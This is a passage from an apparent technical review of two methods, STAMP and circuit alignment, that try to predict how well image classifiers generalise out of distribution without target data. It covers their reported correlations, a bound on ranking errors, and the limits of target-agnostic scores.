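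Two methods from 2026 work without any target data, even unlabelled. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) compares a model's outputs on pairs of images that should get similar answers, such as consecutive chest X-rays of one patient, with its outputs on random pairs. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference within the matched pairs to that within the random pairs. It is close in form to a reliability, since it estimates how much of the variation in the outputs reflects differences between patients rather than differences in how the images were taken.

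Across 44 chest X-ray models, the score had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.86 with performance on three outside datasets and 0.31 on a fourth, which covered only pneumonia. Restricting the score to pneumonia raised the fourth correlation to 0.66. But the models' in-distribution performance predicted the four results slightly better, with a mean correlation of 0.727 compared with 0.715 for the unrestricted score, so anyone with labelled X-rays from the original hospital can choose a model just as well without the score.

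The score seems to add some information. On three of the datasets, it correlated at 0.41 to 0.51 with how far a model's result was above or below what its in-distribution performance predicted. Among 27 ImageNet models, it had a rank correlation of 0.98 with ObjectNet accuracy, and 0.95 after allowing for ordinary accuracy.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, instead score a model by its internal circuits. A circuit here is the small part of the network most responsible for recognising a category. They extract one for each category in each of several training environments, such as photographs and cartoons. A model scores well if its circuit for dogs is similar in photographs and cartoons and different from its circuit for horses. They describe this as a prediction from the weights alone, although extracting the circuits also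 requires training data.

Across 48 models of four designs, the circuit score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy in an environment left out of training, compared with 0.73 for ordinary validation accuracy. In one comparison, an engineer would have had to test the top five models by circuit score to be sure of including the best one, or the top seven by validation accuracy. With only one training environment, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes stable as the number of environments grows, but they assume that better circuit scores go with better accuracy under shift, and their evidence for that assumption comes from the same kind of experiment.

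Neither study tests the method on retrainings of one model, which are much harder to rank correctly. Banerjee and colleagues deliberately fixed the random seeds. Their bound on the chance of ranking two models wrongly is σ²/(*Mm*²), where *m* is the average difference between the models' scores, σ is how much that difference varies between environments, and *M* is the number of environments. If two retrainings differ by 0.01 on average and σ is 0.05, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 5% only with at least 500 environments. Even if the differences were normally distributed, about 68 environments would be needed, and their main dataset has three.

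Even the best score that ignores the target is limited, because it ranks models the same way for every target. Jordan's ResNet-18 runs had almost uncorrelated accuracies on sketches and on odd viewpoints, and no single score can have a correlation above 0.71 with both of two uncorrelated quantities. With four uncorrelated quantities, the limit is 0.5. Very different models are easier to rank because a model that is better under one shift is usually better under others too.

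The models from *ODP-Bench* could show how close current methods come to that ceiling. They include three retrainings of each CIFAR design and five for each setting in several other datasets. Yu and colleagues calculated correlations over all designs together, but anyone could separate the variation between designs from that between seeds without training another model.
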